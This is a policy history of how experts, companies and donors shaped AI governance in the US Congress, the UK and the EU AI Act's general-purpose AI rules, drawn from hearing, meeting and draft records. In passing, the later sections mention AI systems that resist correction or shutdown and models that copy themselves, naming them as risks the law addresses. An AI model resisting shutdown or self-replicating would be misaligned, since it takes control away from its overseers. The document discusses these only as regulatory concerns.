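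The Commons inquiry on the governance of AI opened in October 2022 and ended with a report in May 2024. At its first session, on 25 January 2023, members heard from two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, and two people from business, Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK and Manish Patel, who ran a small AI company. Osborne had also co-founded a company, but he counts as a researcher under the rule because his professorship comes first. Later sessions covered particular fields such as medicine and education, so a total for the whole inquiry would mostly reflect the choice of topics. The opening session, split evenly between researchers and business, is a better test of whom members turned to while they were still learning the subject.

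Companies supplied ten of the 21 witnesses at the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, even without counting the two trade associations. That is roughly five times their usual 9%, according to the long-run shares that Ban and colleagues calculated. Academics supplied six, more than three times the usual 8% for think tanks and universities. The only serving official was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who came to talk about election deepfakes. Companies and professors both gained at the expense of officials, probably because few federal agencies knew much about the newest models in 2023 and Congress called professors and executives instead. This explanation fits the first account about as well as the second.

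### Who got into the Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought that traditional committee hearings were too slow for AI, so he and three colleagues held nine closed meetings, called the Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. The appendix to the Senate AI Working Group's May 2024 roadmap lists everyone who took part. The 174 places went to 169 people, five of whom attended twice.

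Companies had 44% of the places at the Senate's AI Insight Forums. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), an independent count made during the series, found 44 people from industry among 108 attendees (41%) after six forums. The rule used here gives the same percentage for those six. Companies were most heavily represented at the first forum, with 18 of 31 places, including the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and IBM. Miller thought the last forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced, with two civil liberties groups and one union among many technology and defence firms.

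Risk-focused groups had three places in the whole series. Tegmark attended the forum on innovation, Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project the one on privacy and liability, and Malo Bourgon the one on "doomsday scenarios". Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about uncontrollable AI since long before the current boom. Even at the doomsday forum, companies had seven of the 17 places and academics had five. Russell, who attended, told Miller it was a little surprising to find people with a financial interest in denying extreme risk at a discussion of it. The company representatives included Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposes strict AI rules. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had attended an earlier forum.

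These numbers don't fit well with the claim that donors captured the process and crowded out discussion of present harms. Rights groups and unions had 32 places, about ten times as many as the risk-focused groups, and whole meetings dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. But counting by affiliation misses some people who worry about catastrophe. Bengio and Russell are counted as academics, and Anthropic's Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan as company representatives. It also misses some donor money. Open Philanthropy provides nearly all the funding of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and has given grants to the Center for a New American Security. Counting the two people who attended from each with the risk-focused groups raises that total from three to seven, still only 4% of the places.

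A single employer can also receive money from both AI companies and philanthropic donors. Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, received $10 million from Google in three grants from 2016 onwards and $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Google gave about four times as much, yet Bengio asked for a halt to the work that Google was doing. Such grants justify questions about a witness, but they don't reliably predict what the witness will say.

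### What the Brussels meeting counts measure

One in seven speakers at the March 2022 hearing came from industry, but industry's share of private meetings was much larger. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* shows that members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to 12 October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten was with civil society. Industry's share rose as the law took shape, from 56% in 2019 to 2022 to two-thirds in 2023. It was higher still among senior Commission officials, who held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI (about 87%) with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

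Parltrack, a transparency project, collected the meetings that members had declared, and researchers at Corporate Europe Observatory picked out those whose title or related-file field mentioned AI in any language. They then sorted the lobbyists by type from public information, leaving the type blank where they found none. Most members had no duty to declare their meetings, so the data omit some of them, along with telephone calls and dinners. The count gives a ten-minute courtesy call the same weight as a negotiation over a clause. It also leaves out documents, such as the 134-page table of suggested wording that Meta sent to national governments.

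Companies that meet with members do not always oppose regulation either. A carmaker that buys an AI model may want the seller to carry the legal duties, but the count groups buyers and sellers together. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings with members, and OpenAI appeared among the leading lobbyists for the first time, with seven meetings.

The timing of the meetings is more informative than the totals. The busiest month was March 2023, with 67 declared meetings, when Parliament's two rapporteurs proposed putting systems like ChatGPT in the high-risk category. Contacts with the Commission peaked in June and July, just after Parliament had settled its position and the trilogues had begun. Companies lobbied when a draft threatened them, and they went to whichever institution was about to decide, as the company version predicts. Because the number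 of meetings is partly a response to the drafts, a high number isn't by itself a sign that the lobbying worked, and industry may have had 84 meetings because it was losing.

The most surprising figure is probably that only one meeting was with academics. Researchers had other routes to the Commission, including expert groups and its own scientific staff, and some may have attended meetings as representatives of non-profits. If experts influenced the Commission in 2023, they seldom did so through meetings that senior officials had to declare.

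### Paying the staff who write the bills

Members of Congress hear from their staff far more often than from hearing witnesses. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that the foundation had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work in Congress or in federal agencies.

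The three senators who ran the Insight Forums with Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the "Oversight of AI" hearings and was preparing a bill to license advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. At least two fellows attended the first Insight Forum, which was closed to the press.

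The foundation was also funding the organisations that advise Congress. It had given CSET $97 million in two grants since 2019. RAND, a large research institute that works mostly for the government, received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, wrote to other policy groups that about 40 congressional staffers had seen a plan for licensing advanced AI, and asked the groups to keep the plan off the public internet. In September Alstott testified on AI's long-term risks before a Senate subcommittee, alongside the head of CSET. The donor explanation looks much stronger for that panel, which isn't among the four sets of witnesses in the table. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, once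 sat on Horizon's advisory board.

Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the foundation had no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophic risk. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that the programme pursued policy goals, tested applicants for their beliefs or steered them to particular offices. RAND and CSET denied that donors had any say over their conclusions, and RAND said that Alstott's plan was confidential only because it was unfinished. Blumenthal's office replied that the senator makes "his own, independent decisions on policy". Martin Heinrich's office said that its fellow worked under senior staff, and Todd Young's said that its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy.

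An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document weakens the denial about screening. It said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised ideological diversity and asked for no particular worldview. This sounds like a preference that the organisers felt no need to enforce, since a programme with that founder will attract like-minded applicants anyway. The critics have a weaker case on secrecy. Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story for Fortune, called the influence covert, but Politico had found many of the names and placements on Horizon's own website.

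Critics quoted by Politico argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors, and that the donors had ties to both. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main funder Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of its programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine argued that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who attended the first forum, thought that only a few large firms could afford to comply with a licensing system. Whether Levine or Raji is right depends on where a law sets its threshold, because a start-up would face no compliance costs until it crossed the threshold, and heavy ones after that. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI, but Anthropic's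 Clark opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were paying about 35% of the cost of six new AI fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in Congress for 50 years, ran the scheme. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI, had suggested it to the association's head over dinner in July, and the fellows had started by October. They worked for Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, and for three other senators and the Senate Banking Committee. Horizon also contributed $150,000 to the scheme.

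AAAS replied that the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where they went, and Mundie similarly replied that the idea was a personal initiative. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, one of the hosts, explained to Bordelon that congressional offices are "woefully underfunded and understaffed". Offices that can't afford a technical adviser will take a free one. Critics of both schemes, including the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called them conflicts of interest regardless of who paid. TechCongress, a fellowship that began with money from a LinkedIn founder, has since stopped taking corporate money, so a programme can run without it. But it places generalists, and its founder said that just under a third of its fellows manage to stay on in Congress.

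Because donor-paid and company-paid fellows worked in the same two Senate offices, it is hard to attribute either senator's position to one funder. Three years later, Congress still relies on outside advisers. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues for expertise inside Congress to reduce its reliance on industry briefings and fellows.

### Advisers in London and officials in Brussels

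Politico had similarly argued in September 2023 that Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Its October story on Washington went further, saying that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Byline Times reported ties between effective altruist funders and members of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that later became the testing institute. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two listed expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from such funders. Paul Christiano, another member, had advised Open Philanthropy and was sharing a home with its executive director when the foundation granted $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked.

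But the same article also describes a company tie unrelated to effective altruism. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's joint representative for the Bletchley summit, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company. The government department responsible didn't answer questions for the article. Its published policy required appointees to follow its normal rules on conflicts of interest, and required the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, to declare and deal with any conflicts of his own.

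The article goes too far in treating sympathy with effective altruism as a kind of conflict of interest. Very few people had studied the dangers of frontier AI before 2023, and Open Philanthropy had funded a good part of that work. A government looking for specialists would have found Open Philanthropy's grantees even if the foundation had never spoken to a minister. This explains the choice of technical staff better than it explains the decision to build a taskforce around frontier risks.

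In Brussels the equivalent complaint came after the law. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office had links to effective altruism, and that their catastrophe-focused agenda was gaining influence over a rival tradition centred on human rights. The AI Office opened in 2024, so these officials could not, in those jobs, have shaped the text that negotiators settled in December 2023. They may well influence which systemic risks the Commission presses companies about, and the law defines those risks so broadly that this is a considerable power.

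### The money against strict rules

Spending on the other side grew quickly from 2024. OpenAI's declared federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. Investors fought the bill as hard as any developer did, although it would have imposed no duties on them directly. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

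Technology and AI companies spent $50 million on lobbying the federal government in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One, reported by Quartz. The total covers all their federal lobbying, including on matters unrelated to AI safety. Axios' *AI+ Government* notes that the specialist AI firms still spend much less than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and contrasts OpenAI's current lobbying with Altman's support for broad regulation a few years earlier. Pro-AI campaign funds have also begun spending.

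In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy, one of the donors, of funding a global campaign of fear. Fortune (2025) reports that to support this he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw more benefit than harm in AI. The poll is not evidence of what caused that gap, and Americans had plenty of other reasons for doubt, including worry about their jobs. The foundation replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. Sacks was also a venture capitalist who had long argued for leaving the industry alone.

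The counts support the money-and-access account much better for companies than for donors. Companies had the largest share of places at both sets of Senate meetings and two-thirds or more of the declared meetings in Brussels, while risk-focused groups had four of the 206 places in the four sets of witnesses. Donors were strongest in staff and research, which witness lists leave out. In 2023 they at least matched the companies in these areas, with more than a dozen fellows in Washington against six whom the companies had partly paid for. A donor who wanted to influence the wording of a bill had less need for a place at a hearing if a fellow was already helping to draft it.

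## Did the advice come before the text? General-purpose AI in the EU drafts, 2017 to June 2023

The dates on the drafts of the EU's AI Act show that outsiders asked for changes on general-purpose AI before lawmakers made them. Campaigners raised the problem in August 2021, so Brussels had been alerted to it before ChatGPT came out. It is less clear whether the advice worked, because the first draft to name general-purpose AI exempted its developers, and Parliament wrote the strictest version only after ChatGPT. As far as the record shows, hardly any of the advice before 2023 was about catastrophe.

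The Council produced most of these drafts. Its presidency rotates among national governments every six months, and the government holding it writes the compromise texts that the others discuss.

| Event | Next draft | What the draft did about developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021: campaigners and academics comment on the Commission's proposal | 29 November 2021, Slovenian presidency | Exempted them |
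| 21 March 2022: Parliament's hearing | 13 May 2022, French presidency | Gave them most of the high-risk requirements, with wide exceptions |
| 30 November 2022: ChatGPT's release | 6 December 2022, Council's agreed position | Left the Commission to set their duties later |
| March 2023: the pause letter | 14 June 2023, Parliament's position | Put duties on every developer of a foundation model |

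### Two early warnings that lawmakers trimmed

The risk of an AI catastrophe came up in Brussels well before anyone drafted the AI Act. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission for civil-law rules on robots. Mady Delvaux, the member from Luxembourg who wrote it, had warned in her 2016 draft that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades, and that humanity could lose control of its creation and perhaps its ability to ensure its own survival. Parliament kept the remark that AI could one day surpass human intellect but dropped the warning about control and survival.

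The Commission's High-Level Expert Group did something similar two years later. Its draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 had a paragraph on longer-term concerns, such as conscious machines and AI that improves itself without supervision, with a note that the members disagreed strongly about it. In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group still advised keeping an eye on unlikely developments that could do great harm, but it moved the examples to a footnote and added that many people thought them unrealistic.

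The group's 52 members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as well as Catelijne Muller and Andrea Renda, who both spoke at Parliament's hearing in 2022. People who worried about long-term risk therefore had a voice in Brussels almost three years before the Commission proposed a law. If hearing about the danger were enough to make legislators act, these two documents should have affected the proposal, but it is hard to find any effect.

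### A law about uses

In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission proposed treating an AI application as high-risk if both its sector and its intended use involved significant risks. The April 2021 proposal kept to this approach, and most of its demanding requirements depended on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that its provider (the company that puts it on the market) intends. OpenAI had been offering GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, since June 2020.

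Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, attribute the mismatch to the scandals of the preceding years. In 2016 journalists found that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, was biased against Black people. In 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters. Both cases involved fairly ordinary statistics applied to large datasets. Boine and Rolnick argue that lawmakers came to think of AI as that kind of software and to see its harms as the result of bad data. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals, but in 2021 it defined AI as software built with any of a list of techniques, including statistical ones.

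If this is right, events had already influenced the AI Act once, before ChatGPT, by making it a law about biased decisions. That would also help explain why the expert group's longer-term concerns had so little visible effect.

The Council's drafts had included a separate article on general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT was released. This contradicts a claim in the same paper, where Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers realised there was a gap after the release and then decided to add provisions on the subject.

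### The first advice, and a change in the other direction

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August 2021. Brakel (2021), in the copy filed with the Commission as *Feedback from: Future of Life Institute*, predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3". He argued that the proposal should therefore require an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of sorting systems by a few stated purposes. The institute's summary, in Eryk (2021), *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, gave the example that the Commission's draft would regulate an AI that assessed students' performance, but not the same AI when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials.

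Uuk's later account, that the institute warned in 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI, is fair in substance. But the remedy in this passage was to assess each system more widely, whereas the EU eventually created separate duties for the companies that develop general models.

The Future of Life Institute made ten recommendations, and its newsletter put a ban on harmful manipulation first, followed by attention to effects on society and complete risk assessment. Extinction was not among the leading ones. To show what could go wrong with a general model, the institute pointed to sentences in which GPT-3 linked Muslims with bombs and murder. Yet the same newsletter announced a $25 million grant programme for reducing existential risk. The institute probably described other dangers to the Commission because it expected officials writing a product-safety law to take bias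 more seriously.

Other groups commented that month. Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the proposal in a response published on 10 August (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*). In its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the digital rights network EDRi wanted organisations to carry out and publish a human rights impact assessment before using high-risk AI. That request did not concern general-purpose AI or catastrophe, so it is a useful comparison for later.

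Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, produced the next draft. It asked the other governments for written comments on the first 29 articles by 26 October, and 18 member states sent them. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), a partial redraft circulated on 29 November, added Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems. Selling or using such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. A company that sold the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider and have to meet the provider's duties.

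Under Article 52a, a small recruitment firm in Lyon that built a tool on GPT-3 to rank job applicants would have had to show that the tool met the high-risk requirements, including those on training data the firm had never seen. OpenAI would have had no duties for supplying the model.

This was the opposite of what the institute had asked for nearly four months earlier. Uuk writes that the Slovenian presidency "floated the idea" that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but this wording understates what was an exemption. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an academic commentary, treated the change as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law.

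The presidency called its article a clarification, and it may have been one, since a system without an intended purpose was unlikely to count as high-risk under the Commission's text either. The exemption also suited the large American developers, which is consistent with the company version of the money-and-access account but doesn't show that they asked for it.

Article 52a did help the campaigners in one way. The Commission had left them nothing to amend, but now general-purpose AI was a named category with its own article. People who wanted rules for developers could propose replacing that article, and they did so in the spring.

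### What the witnesses asked for on 21 March 2022

Parliament's two lead committees held their three-hour hearing on a Monday afternoon. The fullest published summary of the discussion of general-purpose AI comes from an interested party, the Future of Life Institute, whose *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported the institute's first appearance at the European Parliament.

- Max Tegmark, the institute's president, spoke by video link and asked that general-purpose systems comply with Article 15 of the proposal, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He objected that the exemption moved liability from American or Chinese developers to the European companies using their systems.
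- Stuart Russell called the exemption puzzling to many AI researchers. It made more sense to check accuracy and fairness once, at the large vendor, than at many smaller European firms.
- Muller compared general-purpose AI with chemicals. A manufacturer may not know what a customer will do with a chemical but still has responsibilities.
- Renda thought that the Act assumed one system, one type of risk and one user in a straight line, and that reality would look different.
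- Sarah Chander of EDRi asked for duties on the organisations that use high-risk AI, including the impact assessment that EDRi had requested the previous August.

Muller also discussed biometric identification and what she called the Internet-of-Minds, in which software constantly profiles and nudges people, according to *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act*, a summary by her own organisation, ALLAI. She mentioned REACH, the EU's chemicals law, as a model. Neither summary covers what the industry and Commission speakers said.

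The arguments in these summaries concerned accuracy, cybersecurity, fairness and liability. Nobody appears to have argued that AI could cause mass deaths, although two of the speakers were among the best-known people in the world making that case. Jones had no reason to leave such an argument out of a newsletter for the institute's supporters. The same issue included a story about researchers who had adapted a drug-discovery program to look for chemical weapons and got 40,000 candidates in six hours. So the institute had an example of catastrophic misuse within weeks of the hearing, but Tegmark's reported arguments were about product quality and liability.

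The agreement among the witnesses is less significant than it looks, because three of the five people in the list came from organisations that had already consulted each other, or at least read each other's work. The Future of Life Institute says it developed its position in close consultation with other groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. In its papers that spring, the Institute also borrowed ALLAI's argument about the burden on small companies.

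Members of Parliament were already considering general-purpose AI before the hearing, so its influence on what happened next is uncertain, even though Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, commented there that the Act should have "as few exclusions as possible". Eva Maydell's draft opinion of 3 March contained a recital on general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published the same month, credits Axel Voss, who was drafting the legal affairs committee's opinion, with an earlier version of its definition. It also credits the industry committee with an earlier version of its proposal that a new European AI board monitor technical developments. In these documents the institute was following the members, though it may have suggested the ideas to them in private.

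The dates of Parliament's amendments don't support the case that the hearing shaped them either. The European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), a batch of 218 from the legal affairs committee, is dated 24 March, three days after the hearing. Its *Amendments 127* (2022), with 255 from the industry committee, followed on 31 March. Members and their assistants had probably written most of these amendments before Tegmark spoke.

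### France puts developers back in

The reversal came from the Council. France had taken over the presidency in January 2022, and on 13 May it circulated the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), which replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. The high-risk requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, which general-purpose AI lacked, so the French text required developers of general-purpose AI to read the term as any possible high-risk use.

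Developers whose systems could serve such uses would have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, give users instructions and meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The French left out the requirements on automatic logging and human oversight, which make more sense for a finished product in a particular workplace.

In *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) celebrated France's backing of one of the institute's major positions and noted that the institute had advocated this change since the first draft. But comparing the French articles with those the institute had proposed in March gives a more mixed result.

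| | Future of Life Institute, March 2022 | French presidency, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Every general-purpose system | Those that could be used as high-risk AI or as part of it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Required | Required |
| Other high-risk requirements | "To the fullest extent possible" | Most of them, listed by number |
| Misuse | Developer assesses foreseeable misuse | Developer must act on statistically significant misuse that it detects or learns about |
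| Who checks compliance | An independent body | The developer itself |
| Exceptions | None for small firms or excluded uses | Small and medium-sized firms, and developers that rule out high-risk uses in their instructions |

The last exception could have made Article 4b ineffective. A developer would be exempt from the article if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Jones didn't mention this exception, or that developers would assess themselves.

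The institute's definition of general-purpose AI and the French one list the same five functions in the same order: image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Both copied the list from the recital that accompanied Slovenia's exemption, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), so the overlap is not evidence of the institute's influence. France did not adopt the institute's changes to the wording. The institute's definition covered systems "able" to perform these functions, with "multiple intended and unintended purposes", while the French definition covered functions that the provider intends.

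The article numbers are a more interesting match. The institute had numbered its proposals 4a, 4b and 4c, and the French text used the same numbers two months later. But the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) noted that the presidency was considering a move to Article 4a. So the institute may have suggested the place, or someone close to the negotiations may have told it where the article was going. The match could also be a coincidence, since any new rule inserted just before the prohibitions in Article 5 would naturally be numbered 4a.

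Shortly before the French text appeared, the institute also ran a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor, where Uuk presented proposals for regulating general-purpose AI. The workshop can't have influenced the French draft much, because parliamentary assistants don't write Council texts. It may well have influenced the amendments that the members they worked for were preparing.

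The French justified the change as a matter of fairness along the supply chain, as Muller and Russell had. The institute's May paper based its case on anti-Muslim bias, extremist content, leaked personal data and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a person to commit suicide. In the newsletter, Jones also expressed a longer-term hope that the change would lead developers to take safety more seriously as their models became more capable. The institute seems to have made the sensible bet that a rule justified by present harms would still be in place when the dangerous systems arrived.

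### What members tabled, and what the Council postponed

Members of Parliament's lead committees tabled more than 3,000 amendments, so almost any idea appears somewhere among them. Amendment 717, which Parltrack reproduces and dates to 13 June 2022, would have added a recital under which suppliers of general-purpose AI "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that build on their systems, so that those companies can comply with the law.

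The institute's Article 4a covered the same relationship, but it required the developer to provide instructions and safety information to users and others in the supply chain, comply with Article 15 and keep checking for new risks. Amendment 717 turned these duties into a request in a non-binding recital. Its wording came from a recital in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which asked suppliers of software tools, pre-trained models and data to cooperate, as appropriate, with providers and users. The amendment added general-purpose AI to that sentence.

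One amendment can't represent thousands, but this one illustrates why a mention of general-purpose AI is weak evidence of whose advice the sponsor took. Legislators often respond to a new demand with the mildest language already in the file.

The Council also moved towards caution after the Czech Republic took over its presidency in July 2022. By late September, the Czech compromise text no longer imposed requirements directly on general-purpose AI. Under Article 4b, the Commission would instead define them later through implementing acts, the detailed rules it adopts once a law is in place. Governments agreed the Council's position on 6 December with these provisions unchanged, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* also reported that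 the provision came from an earlier Czech compromise.

The Council's text on general-purpose AI came six days after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but its wording was at least two months old. The dates of official positions alone could therefore wrongly suggest that ChatGPT prompted the text. For the same reason, a civil society letter on general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act* page lists under October 2022, had no visible effect on the Council.

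The December text is also the best available guess at what the EU would have done without ChatGPT. After sixteen months of advice, a hearing and three presidencies, the governments had accepted that developers should have some duties but had not decided which ones. The experts had helped get the subject into the law but had not got the requirements they wanted.

### The pause letter and Article 28b

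In March 2023 the rapporteurs proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and later that month the pause letter appeared. In April twelve members of the European Parliament responded to it with their own public letter, which they described as a call to action on very powerful AI.

The signatories, who controlled the file, included both rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs and two members who had drafted other committees' opinions, from five political groups. They wrote that the AI Act was meant to cover specific high-risk uses, and that they now saw a need for complementary rules for powerful general-purpose systems. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the Act, and asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit. They also urged companies to keep control of the AI they were building.

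This is the closest thing in the EU record to lawmakers acknowledging a catastrophe warning and committing to legislate, though the acknowledgement is guarded. The members shared "some of the concerns", disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements", and didn't take up the six-month pause. They wrote that the arrival of powerful AI in public hands and its rapid improvement over the previous year had prompted them to reflect, rather than the pause letter, which they had taken note of "in this spirit".

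According to the minutes, nine of the twelve had also spoken at the March 2022 hearing. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the hearing did the softening up that Kingdon described, because the members responsible for a bill routinely attend its hearings. Most of the twelve had heard there that exempting general-purpose AI was a mistake. A year later they promised a separate regime for foundation models, which none of the reported speakers had asked for.

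By then, people worried about extinction were not the only ones demanding strict treatment of general-purpose AI. In the same month, Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak and other researchers published the AI Now Institute brief *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, which more than 50 individuals and organisations signed. Gebru had just co-written a reply to the pause letter that criticised its focus on hypothetical future dangers. Because both camps wanted the same change, it is impossible to tell from the change alone which of them lawmakers listened to.

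The lead committees' report followed on 22 May, and the full Parliament debated it on 13 June and voted the next day, according to Parltrack. The text passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Gstrein and colleagues call it the first draft to take full account of the developments in general-purpose AI. Earlier drafts had addressed the subject, but with less substance.

Article 28b, in the official text of the amendments from the European Parliament (2024), applied to every developer of a foundation model, including those who release models as open source. Before putting a model on the market, a developer would have to:

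- identify and reduce the harm that the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and involve independent experts in this work;
- use only training data that it had checked for bias and suitability;
- test the model for performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet standards on energy use, write documentation for companies further down the chain and register the model in an EU database.

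Developers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

One word here, "corrigibility", may show the influence of the safety researchers. In their field it means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting, and it is rare elsewhere. It probably reached a product-safety law through someone who had read that literature, but it doesn't identify the person, and it is one word in a long list.

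Other parts of Article 28b resemble what the institute had proposed in 2022. Both texts address foreseeable risks, call for registration in the EU database and give outsiders a role in checking the model, though Parliament wanted independent experts and the institute had wanted a formal certifying body. But the Act already used foreseeable risks and registration for high-risk AI, so anybody extending it to a new category would have used them too. Parliament's concern with energy, democracy and copyright came from elsewhere.

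Chander's request is a useful comparison because ChatGPT had no obvious bearing on it. In the same vote, Parliament added an Article 29a that required organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. EDRi had asked for this in August 2021, and Chander had repeated the request at the hearing. So advice could get into Parliament's text without ChatGPT's influence, and the advice on general-purpose AI might have done so too, probably in something like the French form. ChatGPT seems to account for the separate regime, its reach to every developer regardless of intended use, and the speed. Parliament went from the rapporteurs' first proposals to a final vote in about three months.

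The institute's language also changed with events. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), its July 2023 advice for the trilogues, opened with warnings from AI pioneers about the "safety threat from advanced AI systems". The institute's papers of the previous year had opened with potholes, skin cancer and the costs to small firms. Catastrophic risk had become respectable enough to lead with. Article 28b, which Parliament had taken into the negotiations a few weeks earlier, still mentioned neither weapons nor loss of human control.

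## Whose words are in the final EU text? The compute threshold and the list of systemic risks

Parliament took Article 28b into the closed negotiations in the summer of 2023. The text that negotiators finished in December identified the most dangerous models partly by how much computing their developers had used, and it listed dangers such as biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Almost all the AI Act's wording on catastrophic risk therefore dates from the last weeks of the talks. Outsiders took no part in the talks, but anyone can trace much of this wording to its sources, because negotiators in a hurry copied it.

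### How the rules nearly disappeared

At a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators seemed ready to split foundation models into two tiers, with strict duties only for the most powerful. Parliament gave up its plan for a single set of rules for all such models, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. Within a week, France and Germany had demanded its withdrawal, and Parliament's team had ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, left that meeting thinking the Act had "maybe 0% or 10% chance", he told the privacy professionals' association IAPP for *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

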